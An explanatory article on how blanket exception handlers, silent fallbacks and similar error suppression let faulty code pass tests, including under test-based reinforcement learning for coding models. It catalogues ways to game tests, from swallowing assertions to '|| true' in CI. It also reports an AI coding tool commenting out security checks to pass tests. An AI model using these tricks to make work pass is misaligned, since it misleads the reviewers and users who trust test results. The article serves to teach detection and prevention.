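# Blanket exception catching and error suppression as a way to pass tests

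## Exceptions, tests and rewards based on tests

Blanket exception catching means wrapping code in a handler that catches every error and then carries on. It is one form of error suppression, which means keeping an error from reaching the caller, the user or the test even though the operation failed. Programmers called this error hiding long before language models wrote code. It matters more now because people use test results both to decide whether to accept AI-written code and to train the systems that write it. Code that hides its errors can pass tests it should fail, so people may accept faulty code and training may reward it.

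### Exceptions and the call stack

A running program is usually several function calls deep, with each function waiting for the one it called to return a value. This chain of unfinished calls is the call stack. An exception is a signal that an operation failed. It stops normal execution and travels up the stack from the function where the failure happened, caller by caller, until something catches it. The code that then runs is called a handler, which Python marks with `except` and many other languages mark with `catch`.

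```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text)
def total(first, second):
    return parse_price(first) + parse_price(second)

try:
    print(total("4.50", "n/a"))
except ValueError as err:
    print("Could not add the prices:", err)
```

`float` raises a `ValueError` because the second price, "n/a", is not a number. `parse_price` has no handler, so it ends without returning a value, and the exception moves up to `total`. `total` has no handler either, so the addition never happens. The call to `total` is inside a `try` block whose `except` line catches `ValueError`, so the handler prints its message and the program continues.

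Without the `try` and `except` lines, the exception would pass up the whole call stack uncaught. Python would then stop the program and print a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the failure and ends with the exception's type and message. The same would happen if the handler named the wrong type, such as `except KeyError` for a `ValueError`.

A narrow exception handler names the type of error it catches. For example, `except ValueError` handles one kind of error and lets every other kind propagate. A broad handler catches all or nearly all exceptions, whatever their cause, and in Python it is usually written `except Exception`. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* describes `Exception` as a wildcard that catches almost everything. The few types it doesn't catch mostly mean that the program should end, such as the one raised when a user presses Control-C. It recommends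 naming types as specifically as possible and letting unexpected exceptions propagate. When a program does catch `Exception`, the usual pattern in the documentation is to log the exception and raise it again so that it still reaches the caller.

A handler covers everything inside its `try` block and everything that code calls, directly or indirectly, so one broad handler near the top of a program intercepts nearly every failure beneath it. Python raises an exception for a misspelt variable name as well as for a lost network connection, so a broad handler that the programmer probably wrote with lost connections in mind also catches the misspelling.

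### What a test checks

A test is a short program that runs other code on a chosen input and decides whether the outcome is acceptable. Researchers call the deciding part the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field, describe it as a procedure that separates a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. They write it as a function D, which returns true or false for a piece of observed behaviour *a*, and compare it with an imagined ground truth G that is always right:

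- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

In general no test oracle can be both. For a person deciding whether to trust a pass, soundness is the property that counts.

Test frameworks, the tools that run tests and collect the results, generally pass a test if it runs to its end and fail it if an exception escapes. Assertions, the checks that programmers write into tests, follow the same rule because an assertion that does not hold raises an exception. PyMOTW's *unittest*, a tutorial on Python's built-in test framework, shows a run of three tests in which one has an assertion that does not hold and another raises an unexpected `RuntimeError`. The framework counts the first as a "failure" and the second as an "error", and the run as a whole fails.

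Three tests of the price function show the kinds that matter for error suppression:

```python
def test_runs(self):
    total("4.50", "2.00")

def test_value(self):
    self.assertEqual(total("4.50", "2.00"), 6.5)

def test_bad_price(self):
    with self.assertRaises(ValueError):
        total("4.50", "n/a")
```

`test_runs` is a no-exception test. It passes whatever `total` returns, whether 0 or the word "done", as long as no exception reaches the test. The Test Smell Catalog's *The Secret Catcher* describes this pattern as a test that seems at first to do no testing, because it has no assertions and relies on the framework to catch any exception the code throws.

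`test_value` is a value test, which compares the result with a known correct answer. Somebody has to work out that answer beforehand, which is easy for two prices but can be very hard for a weather simulation.

`test_bad_price` is a failure-path test, which causes a failure on purpose and checks that the code reports it. Unlike most tests, it fails if the code raises *no* exception. The introductory `unittest` example in the Python documentation includes a failure-path test alongside its value tests. It checks that "foo" in capitals is "FOO", and that splitting a string with the number 2 as the separator raises a `TypeError`.

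The same division appears in research on automatic testing. In *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023) sorted more than 223,000 Java test cases into "No Exception", "Assertion" and "Exception Expected".

### The crash as a built-in check

A no-exception test is useful because a program that crashes has almost certainly gone wrong. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. It relies on general knowledge, so it needs no specification or understanding of what the program is for. It applies to nearly all software, but a tool designed to provoke crashes may be working correctly when one occurs.

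Fuzzing depends on the implicit oracle. A fuzzing tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and reports those that make it crash or hang, so nobody has to write down the right answer for each of millions of inputs, which would be impossible. However, the method mainly catches failures that appear while the program runs. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that it can miss silent semantic faults, where the program finishes normally with a wrong result. In the notation above, an oracle that accepts everything except a crash is close to complete but far from sound.

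Hossain and colleagues measured how many faults the implicit oracle detects by treating an uncaught exception as a test failure. They ran automatically generated tests on about 51,000 injected faults, which are small defects placed in Java code on purpose. Uncaught exceptions alone exposed about 20,500 of them. Assertions written by EvoSuite, a tool that generates Java tests, exposed 9,814 more, and over 20,000 went undetected. The implicit oracle therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the faults those tests caught, but it missed well over half of all the injected faults.

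The same researchers also re-examined 57 real bugs that an earlier study said a neural network had found by writing test oracles. An uncaught exception had exposed 38 of them before any generated check ran. These proportions come from machine-written Java tests, and a careful suite written by hand would give different ones. But they suggest that testing depends heavily on exceptions going uncaught. This protection is also easy to lose, because no line in the test file shows that it exists.

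### Training a model on test results

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, which gains points for bringing the mug nearer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. When the task is to write code, the score can be a test-based reward, computed by running tests on the code the model wrote. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls training on such feedback a standard way to improve language models at programming.

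One round of a common version goes like this:

1. The model receives a programming task and writes several solutions, independently of one another.
2. The training system runs each solution against the task's tests.
3. It turns the results into a reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a solution that passes every test scores 1 and any other scores 0. Under a pass-rate reward, a solution that passes seven tests out of ten scores 0.7.
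4. It compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same task.
5. It adjusts the model so that solutions like the better ones become more likely and solutions like the worse ones less likely.

For the comparison in step 4, the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gives each solution a number called its advantage,

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε),

where r is the solution's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. *Ockhamareto* (2026) describes the update that follows: attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, attempts with a negative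 one less likely. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes using this procedure to train FrogNano, a small coding model from Microsoft Research. Each update used 32 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The tests that define the repair stayed hidden while the model worked. They had to fail on the original code and pass with the task's reference solution. Other tests, which already passed on the original code, checked that the model hadn't broken anything else. The advantage of an attempt then applied to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model had generated in it. A needless handler in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug.

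All of this depends on how much of the task the tests cover. Kim and colleagues extracted the requirements from their problem statements and found that most matched no grading test. The share that matched at least one rose from 28.1 per cent in the first batch of tasks to 37.6 per cent in the fifth. Their tasks are synthetic, and a test may well exercise behaviour that nobody listed as a requirement, so these figures don't measure how many tests are bad.

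The Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that test suites in general are proxies for what somebody wanted. They are easy to run at scale but cover only a small part of the intention behind the task. When a wrong solution passes the tests, training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under the tables instead of putting them away.

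Sources differ on how much intent the term "reward hacking" implies. *The Verification Horizon* reserves it for cases where the model actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet, and treats a pass that results from tests that check too little as an ordinary false positive. NIST, the US standards institute, describes reward hacking as the problem of models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. In its guidance on cheating in evaluations, NIST also leaves aside whether a model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was illegitimate, because the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent.

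The wider usage fits error suppression better, because the pattern may arise without any intent to cheat. A model can write a broad handler because its training data contains thousands of them in human code, or because the surrounding code is full of them. If the attempt passes the tests, the training update makes such handlers more likely, whatever the model's reason for writing one. Showing that training does produce the habit would require separate evidence.

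One task in *FrogNano* involves an outlier detector that raises a `ValueError` when the user asks for an interval containing all of the data. The detector should instead accept that interval and mark no samples as outliers. A programmer could correct the calculation, or wrap it in `except Exception` and return "no outliers" whenever anything goes wrong. The second approach is a silent fallback, which returns a default or substitute value after a failure without telling the caller. "No outliers" is the right answer for this interval, so the fallback would pass a test that only checks that no exception is raised, and also a test of the returned value on that one input. But for any other data on which the calculation breaks, the detector would report no outliers without having computed the result.

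## How a suppressed error turns a failing test into a pass

### One mistake and five tests

A broad exception handler can make a program pass more tests without fixing its bug. The function below should average the `price` column of a CSV file and return 0.0 if the file has no rows, but it contains one bug.

```python
import csv

def average_price(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        prices = [float(row["Price"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f)]
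    if not prices:
        return 0.0
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

`csv.DictReader` turns each row into a dictionary, a collection of values that a program looks up by key. According to the Python documentation's *csv* page, the keys come from the file's first row and the values normally stay strings. The function therefore calls `float`. The first row of these files contains `price` with a lowercase p. Python treats `"Price"` as a different key, so the lookup raises a `KeyError` on the first row of data.

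Suppose the function has these five tests, and that `known.csv` contains two prices, 10.00 and 15.00:

```python
def test_1_runs(self):
    average_price("normal.csv")

def test_2_type(self):
    self.assertIsInstance(average_price("normal.csv"), float)

def test_3_empty(self):
    self.assertEqual(average_price("empty.csv"), 0.0)

def test_4_known(self):
    self.assertEqual(average_price("known.csv"), 12.5)

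def test_5_missing(self):
    with self.assertRaises(FileNotFoundError):
        average_price("missing.csv")
```

One way to respond to the `KeyError` is to correct the column name. Another is to put the whole body of the function inside a `try` block and end it like this:

```python
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

| Test | No handler | Broad handler, returns 0.0 | Column name corrected |
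|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A normal file causes no exception | fail | pass | pass |
| 2. The result is a float | fail | pass | pass |
| 3. An empty file gives 0.0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 4. A known file gives 12.5 | fail | fail | pass |
| 5. A missing file raises `FileNotFoundError` | pass | fail | pass |
| Score on all five tests | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Score on tests 1 to 3 only | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

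If the suite contains only tests 1 to 3, the handler and the real fix both pass every test, so an all-or-nothing reward would give each of them 1. With all five tests, the handler would still earn 0 under an all-or-nothing reward, but it would raise the function's score from 0.4 to 0.6 under a pass-rate reward.

Test 1 passes because the handler catches the `KeyError` before it reaches the test. Test 2 passes because 0.0 is a float. Test 3 never triggered the error, because a file with no rows gives the function nothing to look up. But it establishes 0.0 as a valid result, so a caller who receives 0.0 can't tell whether the file was empty or the calculation failed.

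The handler also breaks how the function treats missing files. The original let the `FileNotFoundError` through, as test 5 requires, but the new version returns 0.0. The handler also hides the `KeyError: 'Price'` at the end of the traceback, which nearly identifies the mistake, so test 4 reports only that 0.0 is not equal to 12.5.

Tests as weak as test 1 are normal practice. michael.foord (2012), a developer of `unittest`, wrote on Python's bug tracker that the opposite of `assertRaises` is just calling the code, and that a comment explaining why is enough documentation. This advice is sound as long as the code lets its exceptions propagate.

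If somebody corrects the column name, the function would pass tests 1 to 4 and fail only test 5, but the handler can still cause a wrong average. `DictReader` fills in `None` when a row has fewer fields than the header, and `float(None)` raises a `TypeError`. The handler would catch that error, so one truncated row in a file of ten thousand would turn the average into 0.0.

### Which exceptions a Python handler catches

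Python's exception types form a family tree, and a handler catches the type it names together with every type beneath it. The Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* page gives the full tree, of which these branches matter most here:

```text
BaseException
 ├── KeyboardInterrupt
 ├── SystemExit
 └── Exception
      ├── AssertionError
      ├── LookupError
      │    └── KeyError
      ├── NameError
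      ├── OSError
      │    └── FileNotFoundError
      ├── RuntimeError
      │    └── NotImplementedError
      └── SyntaxError
```

`except Exception` catches the `KeyError` from the wrong column name and the `FileNotFoundError` from the missing file. It also catches a `SyntaxError`, which Python can raise when one file imports another that isn't valid code.

`NotImplementedError` is a particularly awkward member of the family. Programmers raise it, as the Python documentation notes, to mark a place where the real implementation still has to be written. A broad handler treats that marker like any other failure:

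```python
def average_price(path):
    raise NotImplementedError

def price_report(path):
    try:
        return average_price(path)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

If tests 1 to 3 called `price_report` instead of `average_price`, they would all pass, although nobody has written the averaging at all.

An `except` clause can also name no exception type, in which case it matches any exception, according to the Python documentation's *Compound statements* page. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for likely mistakes, warns about this "bare except", and its explanation of the warning, *bare-except / W0702*, says the pattern is equivalent to `except BaseException`. A bare except therefore catches `KeyboardInterrupt`, which Control-C raises, and `SystemExit`, which `sys.exit()` raises.

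Catching `SystemExit` matters for testing because programs raise it to report failure to whatever started them. The number passed to `sys.exit()` becomes the program's exit status, and by convention 0 means success and any other number means failure.

```python
try:
    if average_price("sales.csv") == 0.0:
        sys.exit(1)
except:
    pass
```

Here the programmer wanted the script to exit with status 1 if the average was zero. The bare `except` catches the `SystemExit`, so the script runs to its end and exits with status 0. A test that checks only the exit status will pass. `except Exception` would have let the script exit with status 1, because `SystemExit` is deliberately not a subclass of `Exception`, to prevent this kind of accident.

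Galindo Salgado and Cannon (2024) formally proposed in *PEP 760* that Python reject bare excepts. They argued that a reader can't tell whether the programmer meant to catch `SystemExit` and `KeyboardInterrupt` or forgot about them. They later withdrew the proposal. It would have made little difference to error suppression, because `except Exception` would have stayed legal and the accompanying conversion tool would have rewritten each bare except as `except BaseException`, which behaves the same way.

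`AssertionError` is a subclass of `Exception`, so a program's `except Exception` handler can swallow a test's own assertion failure if the assertion runs inside the program's `try` block. A Python `assert` statement raises an `AssertionError` when its condition is false. The assertion methods of `unittest` raise whatever exception type the test class specifies for failures. Storchaka (2022) confirms in a bug-tracker discussion, *Reference says AssertionError is raised by `assert`, but not all AssertionErrors are*, that the default is `AssertionError`.

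This sounds unlikely, because a test normally calls the program and checks the result afterwards, outside any of the program's handlers. But some functions take another function as an argument and call it for each item they process. Programmers call the function they pass in a callback, and a test may well put its assertion there:

```python
def for_each_row(path, callback):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
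        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            try:
                callback(row)
            except Exception:
                pass

def test_prices_are_positive(self):
    def check(row):
        self.assertGreater(float(row["price"]), 0)
    for_each_row("refunds.csv", check)
```

If `refunds.csv` contains a price of −5, the assertion raises an `AssertionError` inside `for_each_row`. The handler there discards the error, so the test passes. The test would pass for any file that Python can read.

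The same thing happened to users of pytest, a widely used alternative to `unittest`. In the bug report *OutcomeException should not be a subclass of Exception*, thiefmaster (2014) showed a callback that called `pytest.fail`, the function for failing a test on purpose, inside application code with `except Exception: pass`. The test passed. In pytest's current source code, the exception behind `pytest.fail` does not inherit from `Exception`, so `except Exception` no longer catches it. A bare `except` still does, and `except Exception` still catches failures from the plain `assert` statements that make up most pytest tests, because those raise `AssertionError`.

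A broad exception handler can hide the failure of a program's internal checks just as easily. A programmer might add `assert len(prices) == row_count` to a long calculation so that it stops if it has lost any rows. If the calculation is inside a broad handler that returns 0.0 on any error, the handler catches the `AssertionError` and returns 0.0.

### Forms of suppression inside the program

The handler that returns 0.0 is only one form of suppression. Other forms make different tests pass, and several contain no handler, so a search for `except` won't find them.

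The plainest form is the empty handler, which catches the exception and does nothing.

```python
def save_report(text, path):
    try:
        with open(path, "w") as f:
            f.write(text)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

This form gets past no-exception tests, and it works best in functions that perform an action rather than calculate a value. `save_report` returns `None` whether or not the write succeeds, so a test would have to read the file afterwards to detect a failure. An empty handler around the whole body of `average_price` would be less effective. It would pass test 1 but return `None` for a normal file, which fails test 2. In total it would pass 2 of 5 tests, the same number as with no handler.

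An empty handler in Python can also be written as `with contextlib.suppress(Exception):`. On the bug tracker, ncoghlan (2016) described `suppress` as shorthand for a very common pattern. It is harmless when used to suppress one expected error.

An empty handler does more subtle damage inside a loop:

```python
for row in csv.DictReader(f):
    try:
        prices.append(float(row["Price"]))
    except Exception:
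        pass
```

With the wrong column name, every row fails, the list of prices stays empty, and the function returns 0.0, as it would for an empty file. The function opens the file outside the `try` block, so a missing file still raises an exception. This version passes tests 1, 2, 3 and 5. With the right column name, it passes all five but still drops every row whose price it can't read. If half of the prices in a file are "n/a", the caller gets the average of the other half with no sign that any are missing. Only a test that includes an unreadable price would reveal this.

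Many handlers write a message to a log and continue:

```python
except Exception as err:
    logging.warning("Could not read prices: %s", err)
    return 0.0
```

Logging the error helps a person who later searches the logs more than an empty handler would, but it doesn't change the test results. The function still returns 0.0 and gets the same 3 of 5, because an ordinary test doesn't read the log. The person running the tests may not see the message either. According to the Python documentation, the `--buffer` option in `unittest` discards whatever the code prints during a passing test, so suppressing the error can also hide the message about it. Replacing `return 0.0` with `raise` would keep the log message and let the test fail.

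A default value gets past more tests the more closely it resembles a real answer. `None` often fails a check of the result's type, while 0.0, an empty list or an empty string passes one. A default also passes any value test whose correct answer happens to equal it:

```python
def find_orders(customer):
    try:
        return database.search(customer)
    except Exception:
        return []
```

If a search function catches database errors and returns an empty list, a test that searches for an unknown customer and expects an empty list will pass even with the database switched off. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a checklist of 15 ways code can conceal failure, includes return values that make it hard to tell absence from failure.

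Narrowing the handler doesn't fix this. If `average_price` used `except KeyError` instead of `except Exception`, the `FileNotFoundError` would reach the caller again and the score would rise to 4 of 5, but the average would still be wrong for every file that has any rows. Of the five tests, only the comparison with 12.5 would detect this.

Some functions return a status instead of a result, and then the handler can simply return the status that means success:

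```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        logging.warning("insert failed")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

This version passes a test that checks a value. Comparing the status with "ok" is a proper comparison against a known correct answer, but it checks only the status the function returns, not whether the order was inserted. To catch the suppressed error, a test would have to read the order back from the database, or make the insertion fail and check that the status changes.

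Parris uses a function like this as his main example and calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", meaning that a system's visible outputs match its internal success or failure. His version also ignores the storage call's return value, so it would return "ok" even if the call reported failure through that value instead of an exception. His checklist also covers programs that catch a failure during start-up and keep running. For example, a web service might fail to connect to its database, log the problem, and still report "ready" when a test checks whether it is running.

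Needless defaults prevent the exception from arising in the first place. Python's `row["Price"]` raises a `KeyError` if the key is missing, but `row.get("Price", 0)` returns 0. For attributes, which are named values attached to an object, `getattr` can do the same:

```python
prices = [float(row.get("Price", 0)) for row in csv.DictReader(f)]
timeout = getattr(config, "timeout", 30)
```

Both are reasonable for optional data. The price isn't optional here, so the default only hides the misspelt column name. With this default and no handler, `average_price` passes tests 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is more than it passes with the broad handler. A failure-path test for a missing file doesn't catch the misspelling, because the function still reports missing files correctly. The `getattr` line is even harder to catch because 30 seconds is a plausible time limit. If somebody misspells the setting's name,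 the program will ignore the configured value until somebody notices.

A more elaborate fallback replaces the data that failed to load:

```python
try:
    rows = load_sales("sales.csv")
except Exception:
    rows = [{"price": "12.00"}, {"price": "13.00"}]
```

Everything after this point runs normally on invented sales. The results have the right type and a believable size, so they pass checks that would catch a zero, such as a test that the average price lies between 5 and 20. These two rows average 12.5, so a test that expects that value would also pass. The tests pass whether the programmer meant to deceive or wrote the rows as sample data while the real file was unavailable and then forgot them.

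A substitute can also hide a failure even when it is correct. A programmer who has to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, might catch any failure of the new kernel and call the existing library routine instead. The answers are then right, so every test that checks only their values passes, although the new kernel may never have worked. To detect this, a test would have to check which code produced the answer.

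Python can also lose an exception through its clean-up syntax. A `finally` block runs whether or not the code before it succeeded, and programmers use it for jobs such as closing files. If the block contains a `return`, Python discards any exception that was on its way out:

```python
def safe_average(path):
    result = 0.0
    try:
        result = average_price(path)
    finally:
        return result
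```

This function returns the average when the calculation works and 0.0 when it doesn't. Unlike `except Exception`, it also discards `SystemExit` and `KeyboardInterrupt`. The Python documentation discourages this pattern, and Python has issued a warning about it since version 3.14.

Exceptions can also get lost in background work. If a function starts a thread, a second line of execution that runs alongside the first, an exception in that thread doesn't reach the function. Python prints a traceback and the thread ends, while the function returns as usual. A test that checks only that the function raises no exception can therefore pass even though the background work failed. Parris includes unsupervised background tasks in his checklist for this kind of reason.

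Not every sign of trouble is an exception. Python also has warnings, which are messages about doubtful behaviour that normally let the program continue, and many projects use a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data without running the code. A programmer can switch both off:

```python
warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")

def average_price(path: str) -> float:
    return None  # type: ignore
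```

The first line silences all later warnings. Some teams run their tests with `python -W error`, which turns warnings into exceptions so that they fail the test. A filter set inside the program overrides that option, so the tests pass again. The comment on the last line stops the type checker from reporting that the function is declared to return a float but returns `None`. The comment has no effect when the program runs, so tests 1 to 3 would give the same results as before. It does let the code pass the type check that some projects require before accepting a change.

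Suppressing a warning isn't always wrong. For example, pytest's source code contains a suppression comment that names the single warning it turns off. Blanket suppression comments, like broad exception handlers, also hide problems that nobody has anticipated.

The most drastic option is to remove the check that raises the exception. A function that should refuse an expired login might begin with:

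```python
# if token.expired:
#     raise PermissionError("login expired")
```

With these lines commented out, a test that used to stop at the `PermissionError` runs to the end. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. One involved commenting out security logic to get past failing tests. They rated it 3 on a five-point severity scale, as an example of silent degradation. A failure-path test that presents an expired login and expects a refusal would expose the change, if the suite has one.

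### Suppression in the test file and the test command

Errors can also be suppressed outside the program, in the test file or in the command that runs the tests. Suppression in the test file changes how a test evaluates the code, while suppression in the command changes how the result of the whole run is reported to people and other tools. Running a clean copy of the tests with a separate command removes both. It doesn't remove suppression inside the program, because those handlers are part of the code under test.

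In a test file, a handler around the assertion is enough:

```python
def test_4_known(self):
    try:
        self.assertEqual(average_price("known.csv"), 12.5)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Test 4 now passes with every version of the function, for the same reason the callback test did. TRACE, a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in code, lists exception suppression among its test modifications.

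`unittest` also has official ways to set a test aside. The `skip` marker prevents a test from running, and `expectedFailure` counts a failing test as a success. Both have legitimate uses, such as skipping a Windows-only test on Linux. But the last line of the output can mislead a hurried reader. In one example from the Python documentation, the framework skips all four tests, including one that contains only an instruction to fail, and the output ends with "Ran 4 tests" and "OK (skipped=4)".

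The command that runs the tests reports its overall result through an exit status, like any other program. Many teams have a continuous integration (CI) service that runs the command after every change and shows a green tick if the status is 0. Either of these lines produces a green tick for a failing suite in Bash, a common command-line shell, with its default settings:

```bash
python -m unittest || true
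python -m unittest 2>&1 | tee test.log
```

The first line runs `true`, a command that always succeeds, whenever the tests fail. CI services have settings with the same effect, such as `continue-on-error: true` in GitHub Actions. The second line, which is easier to write by accident, sends the test output through `tee` to save a copy to a file. Bash then reports the exit status of `tee` instead of that of the tests. In both cases the output still lists every failed test.

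## Telling suppression from sound defensive code

An empty handler can be harmless in one place and destroy data in another.

```python
try:
    connection.close()
except OSError:
    pass

try:
    journal.recover()
except OSError:
    pass
```

If the first handler runs while a program is shutting down, a connection that fails to close rarely matters, because the program is about to end anyway. The second handler copies a bug that Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, found in HDFS, a system for storing files across many machines. Its `try` block replays a record of recent changes to users' data. If the replay fails and the program carries on, those changes can be lost without anyone noticing.

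Defensive code is meant to keep working or fail in a controlled way when inputs are bad or outside services fail. It can contain exactly the same exception handler as code that suppresses errors. The two differ in what the failed operation was for and what the rest of the program does next, so a reviewer has to look beyond the handler.

### Five questions about a handler

Five questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

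1. Can this failure happen in normal operation, or only through a bug?
2. Does the handler name the exceptions it expects?
3. Is the fallback value correct for the caller, or merely of the right type?
4. Can the caller tell the fallback from success?
5. Does the specification ask for continued service?

Some exceptions occur however good the code is, because networks drop connections, disks fill up and users type letters into number fields. Others come from mistakes in the program, such as a misspelt column name, which a handler can't repair. If only a bug can raise the exception, the code around it should normally let the exception propagate. Programmers also misjudge which exceptions are impossible. An empty handler for an exception they think can't happen has an effect only if they are wrong, and then it hides a bug. Yuan and colleagues found such a handler in HBase, a distributed database,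 with the comment "Will never happen". The exception could occur if a number grew too large for its type, and ignoring it could have lost data.

A handler that names `TimeoutError` shows which failure the programmer planned for and lets the others through. The length of the `try` block also matters, because an `except KeyError` meant for a single dictionary lookup will, if wrapped around forty lines, also catch failed lookups the programmer didn't anticipate.

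To judge a fallback value, it helps to state what it means to the code that receives it. An empty list of orders means the customer has ordered nothing, and a price of 0 means the product is free. If such a statement could be false when the operation fails, the value is wrong, even if its type is correct.

A function can signal a failure to its caller by raising an exception, by returning `None` where every success returns a number, or by adding a field that marks the result as a substitute. A log message alone isn't enough. Parris's term "failure truthfulness" refers to the same idea. The caller doesn't need a signal if, and only if, the fallback is itself a correct answer.

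A specification may well require a system to stay up, but that requirement applies to the system as a whole and rarely means that every function must return something. If the specification doesn't cover a failure, raising the exception is safer, because the caller can still catch it and continue but can't respond to a failure that the function has hidden.

A handler can still be sound if the answers to one or two of these questions are bad. But if its fallback is wrong and can't be told apart from success, it is suppression, regardless of the other answers.

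### Four cases

| | Timeout with a retry | Missing optional setting | Failed price lookup returns 0 | Web server returns status 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it happen in normal operation? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the handler also catches bugs | Yes, but the handler also catches bugs |
| Does the handler name its exceptions? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is the value correct for the caller? | Yes, it is a real result | Yes, by definition | No | Yes |
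| Can the caller tell? | Yes, by the final exception | No, but it has no need to | No | Yes |
| Does the specification ask for continued service? | It makes no difference | Yes, through the documented default | Perhaps, but not with false prices | Yes |
| Verdict | Sound | Sound | Suppression | Sound |

The first case is a function that downloads exchange rates and tries up to three times:

```python
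def fetch_rates():
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return download(RATES_URL, timeout=5)
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

After the third timeout, the function raises the exception again, so the caller receives either real rates or an error. Without the `if` and `raise` lines, the loop would end and the function would return `None`. Whether this retry is sound therefore depends on what happens after the last attempt.

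Retries have their own risks. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes them as protection against brief, random faults such as a lost network packet. AWS engineers also monitor how often retries happen, because a service can run for months before it starts retrying heavily in a situation nobody has tested. Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload often triggers retries, which then make the overload worse.

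After a timeout, the caller also may not know whether the operation took place. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* notes that it is not always possible to know whether something failed. Downloading exchange rates twice does no harm, but the same loop around a payment could charge the customer twice unless the payment service recognised repeated requests.

The second case reads a setting that the program's documentation describes as optional, with a default of 20:

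```python
def page_size(settings):
    try:
        return settings["page_size"]
    except KeyError:
        return 20
```

Leaving the setting out is normal, and 20 is then correct because the documentation defines it as the default. The caller doesn't need to know whether the number came from the file. The same lines would be wrong for a setting the program needs, such as its database address. Even for the page size, a misspelt name can go unnoticed, as with the `getattr` default for a time limit. A start-up check for unrecognised setting names would catch a user's typing error. A value test that sets the page size to 50 would expose a misspelling in the program's own code.

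The third case is a shop's price lookup:

```python
def price_of(product):
    try:
        return catalogue.lookup(product)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

A catalogue database can fail in normal operation, so some handling is reasonable. But returning 0 gives a false price, which the checkout code can't distinguish from the price of a free sample. Even if the code caught only database exceptions, the shop would still give products away whenever the database was down. A better version lets the exception reach the code that builds the page, which can show "price unavailable" and disable the purchase button while the rest of the shop stays open.

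Now suppose the function looks up a loyalty discount instead, and the shop has decided to charge full price whenever the discount service is down. With a narrower exception type, the same handler would be correct, because a discount of 0 means full price. The handler doesn't record the shop's decision, so the reviewer has to find it in the specification or ask somebody.

The last case is the outermost function of a web server. Status 500 is the standard code a server returns when it fails to process a request.

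```python
def handle(request):
    try:
        return route(request)
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("request failed")
        return Response("Internal server error", status=500)
```

This handler catches everything, including bugs, but it is sound because its response is accurate and the client can recognise it as a failure. One broken page shouldn't stop the server from answering everybody else. A reviewer who looked only for broad handlers would reject this code. The handler would be suppressing the error if it returned an empty page with status 200, which means success.

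If a request fails halfway, the program still has to undo any changes the request made to the database before carrying on. The server's tests also have to check the status, because a test that only checks that `handle` raises no exception will pass even if every page is broken.

### The case for stopping visibly

Programmers have long disagreed about how readily a program should carry on after an error. A program that fails fast stops visibly as soon as something breaks an assumption. Shore (2004) argues in *Fail Fast* that this practice, despite how it sounds, makes software more robust because bugs become easier to find and fewer reach customers.

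His example is a function that reads the maximum number of connections from a configuration file. One version returns 10 if the setting is missing. If a developer makes a typo in the file during an upgrade, everything seems fine until customers notice slowdowns, and finding the cause could take days. The other version raises an exception that names the missing setting and the file, and the developer fixes the typo in 30 seconds. These times are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible because the exception appears much sooner and closer to the mistake than the slowdown does.

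In *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, Shore replied to a reader that he had imagined a file that only developers edit. If users edited the file, he would still fail fast, but with a friendlier interface, such as a scanner that reports all the problems at once.

A program can fail fast without crashing in front of its users. Shore considers a crash inappropriate in released software and recommends a global handler that catches unexpected exceptions and reports them to the developers. In his example, a batch-processing system reports the failed job, pages an administrator and moves on to the next job. He advises against catch-all handlers elsewhere in the program because they would prevent exceptions from reaching the global handler. The web server above follows this design.

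A related approach, which some programmers call "offensive programming", separates failures that come from outside the program, such as invalid input or a full disk, from mistakes inside it, such as a function called with impossible arguments. The program should handle outside failures but stop when it detects an internal mistake. Programmers who follow this approach also remove default values and fallback code that could hide a defect in the main code.

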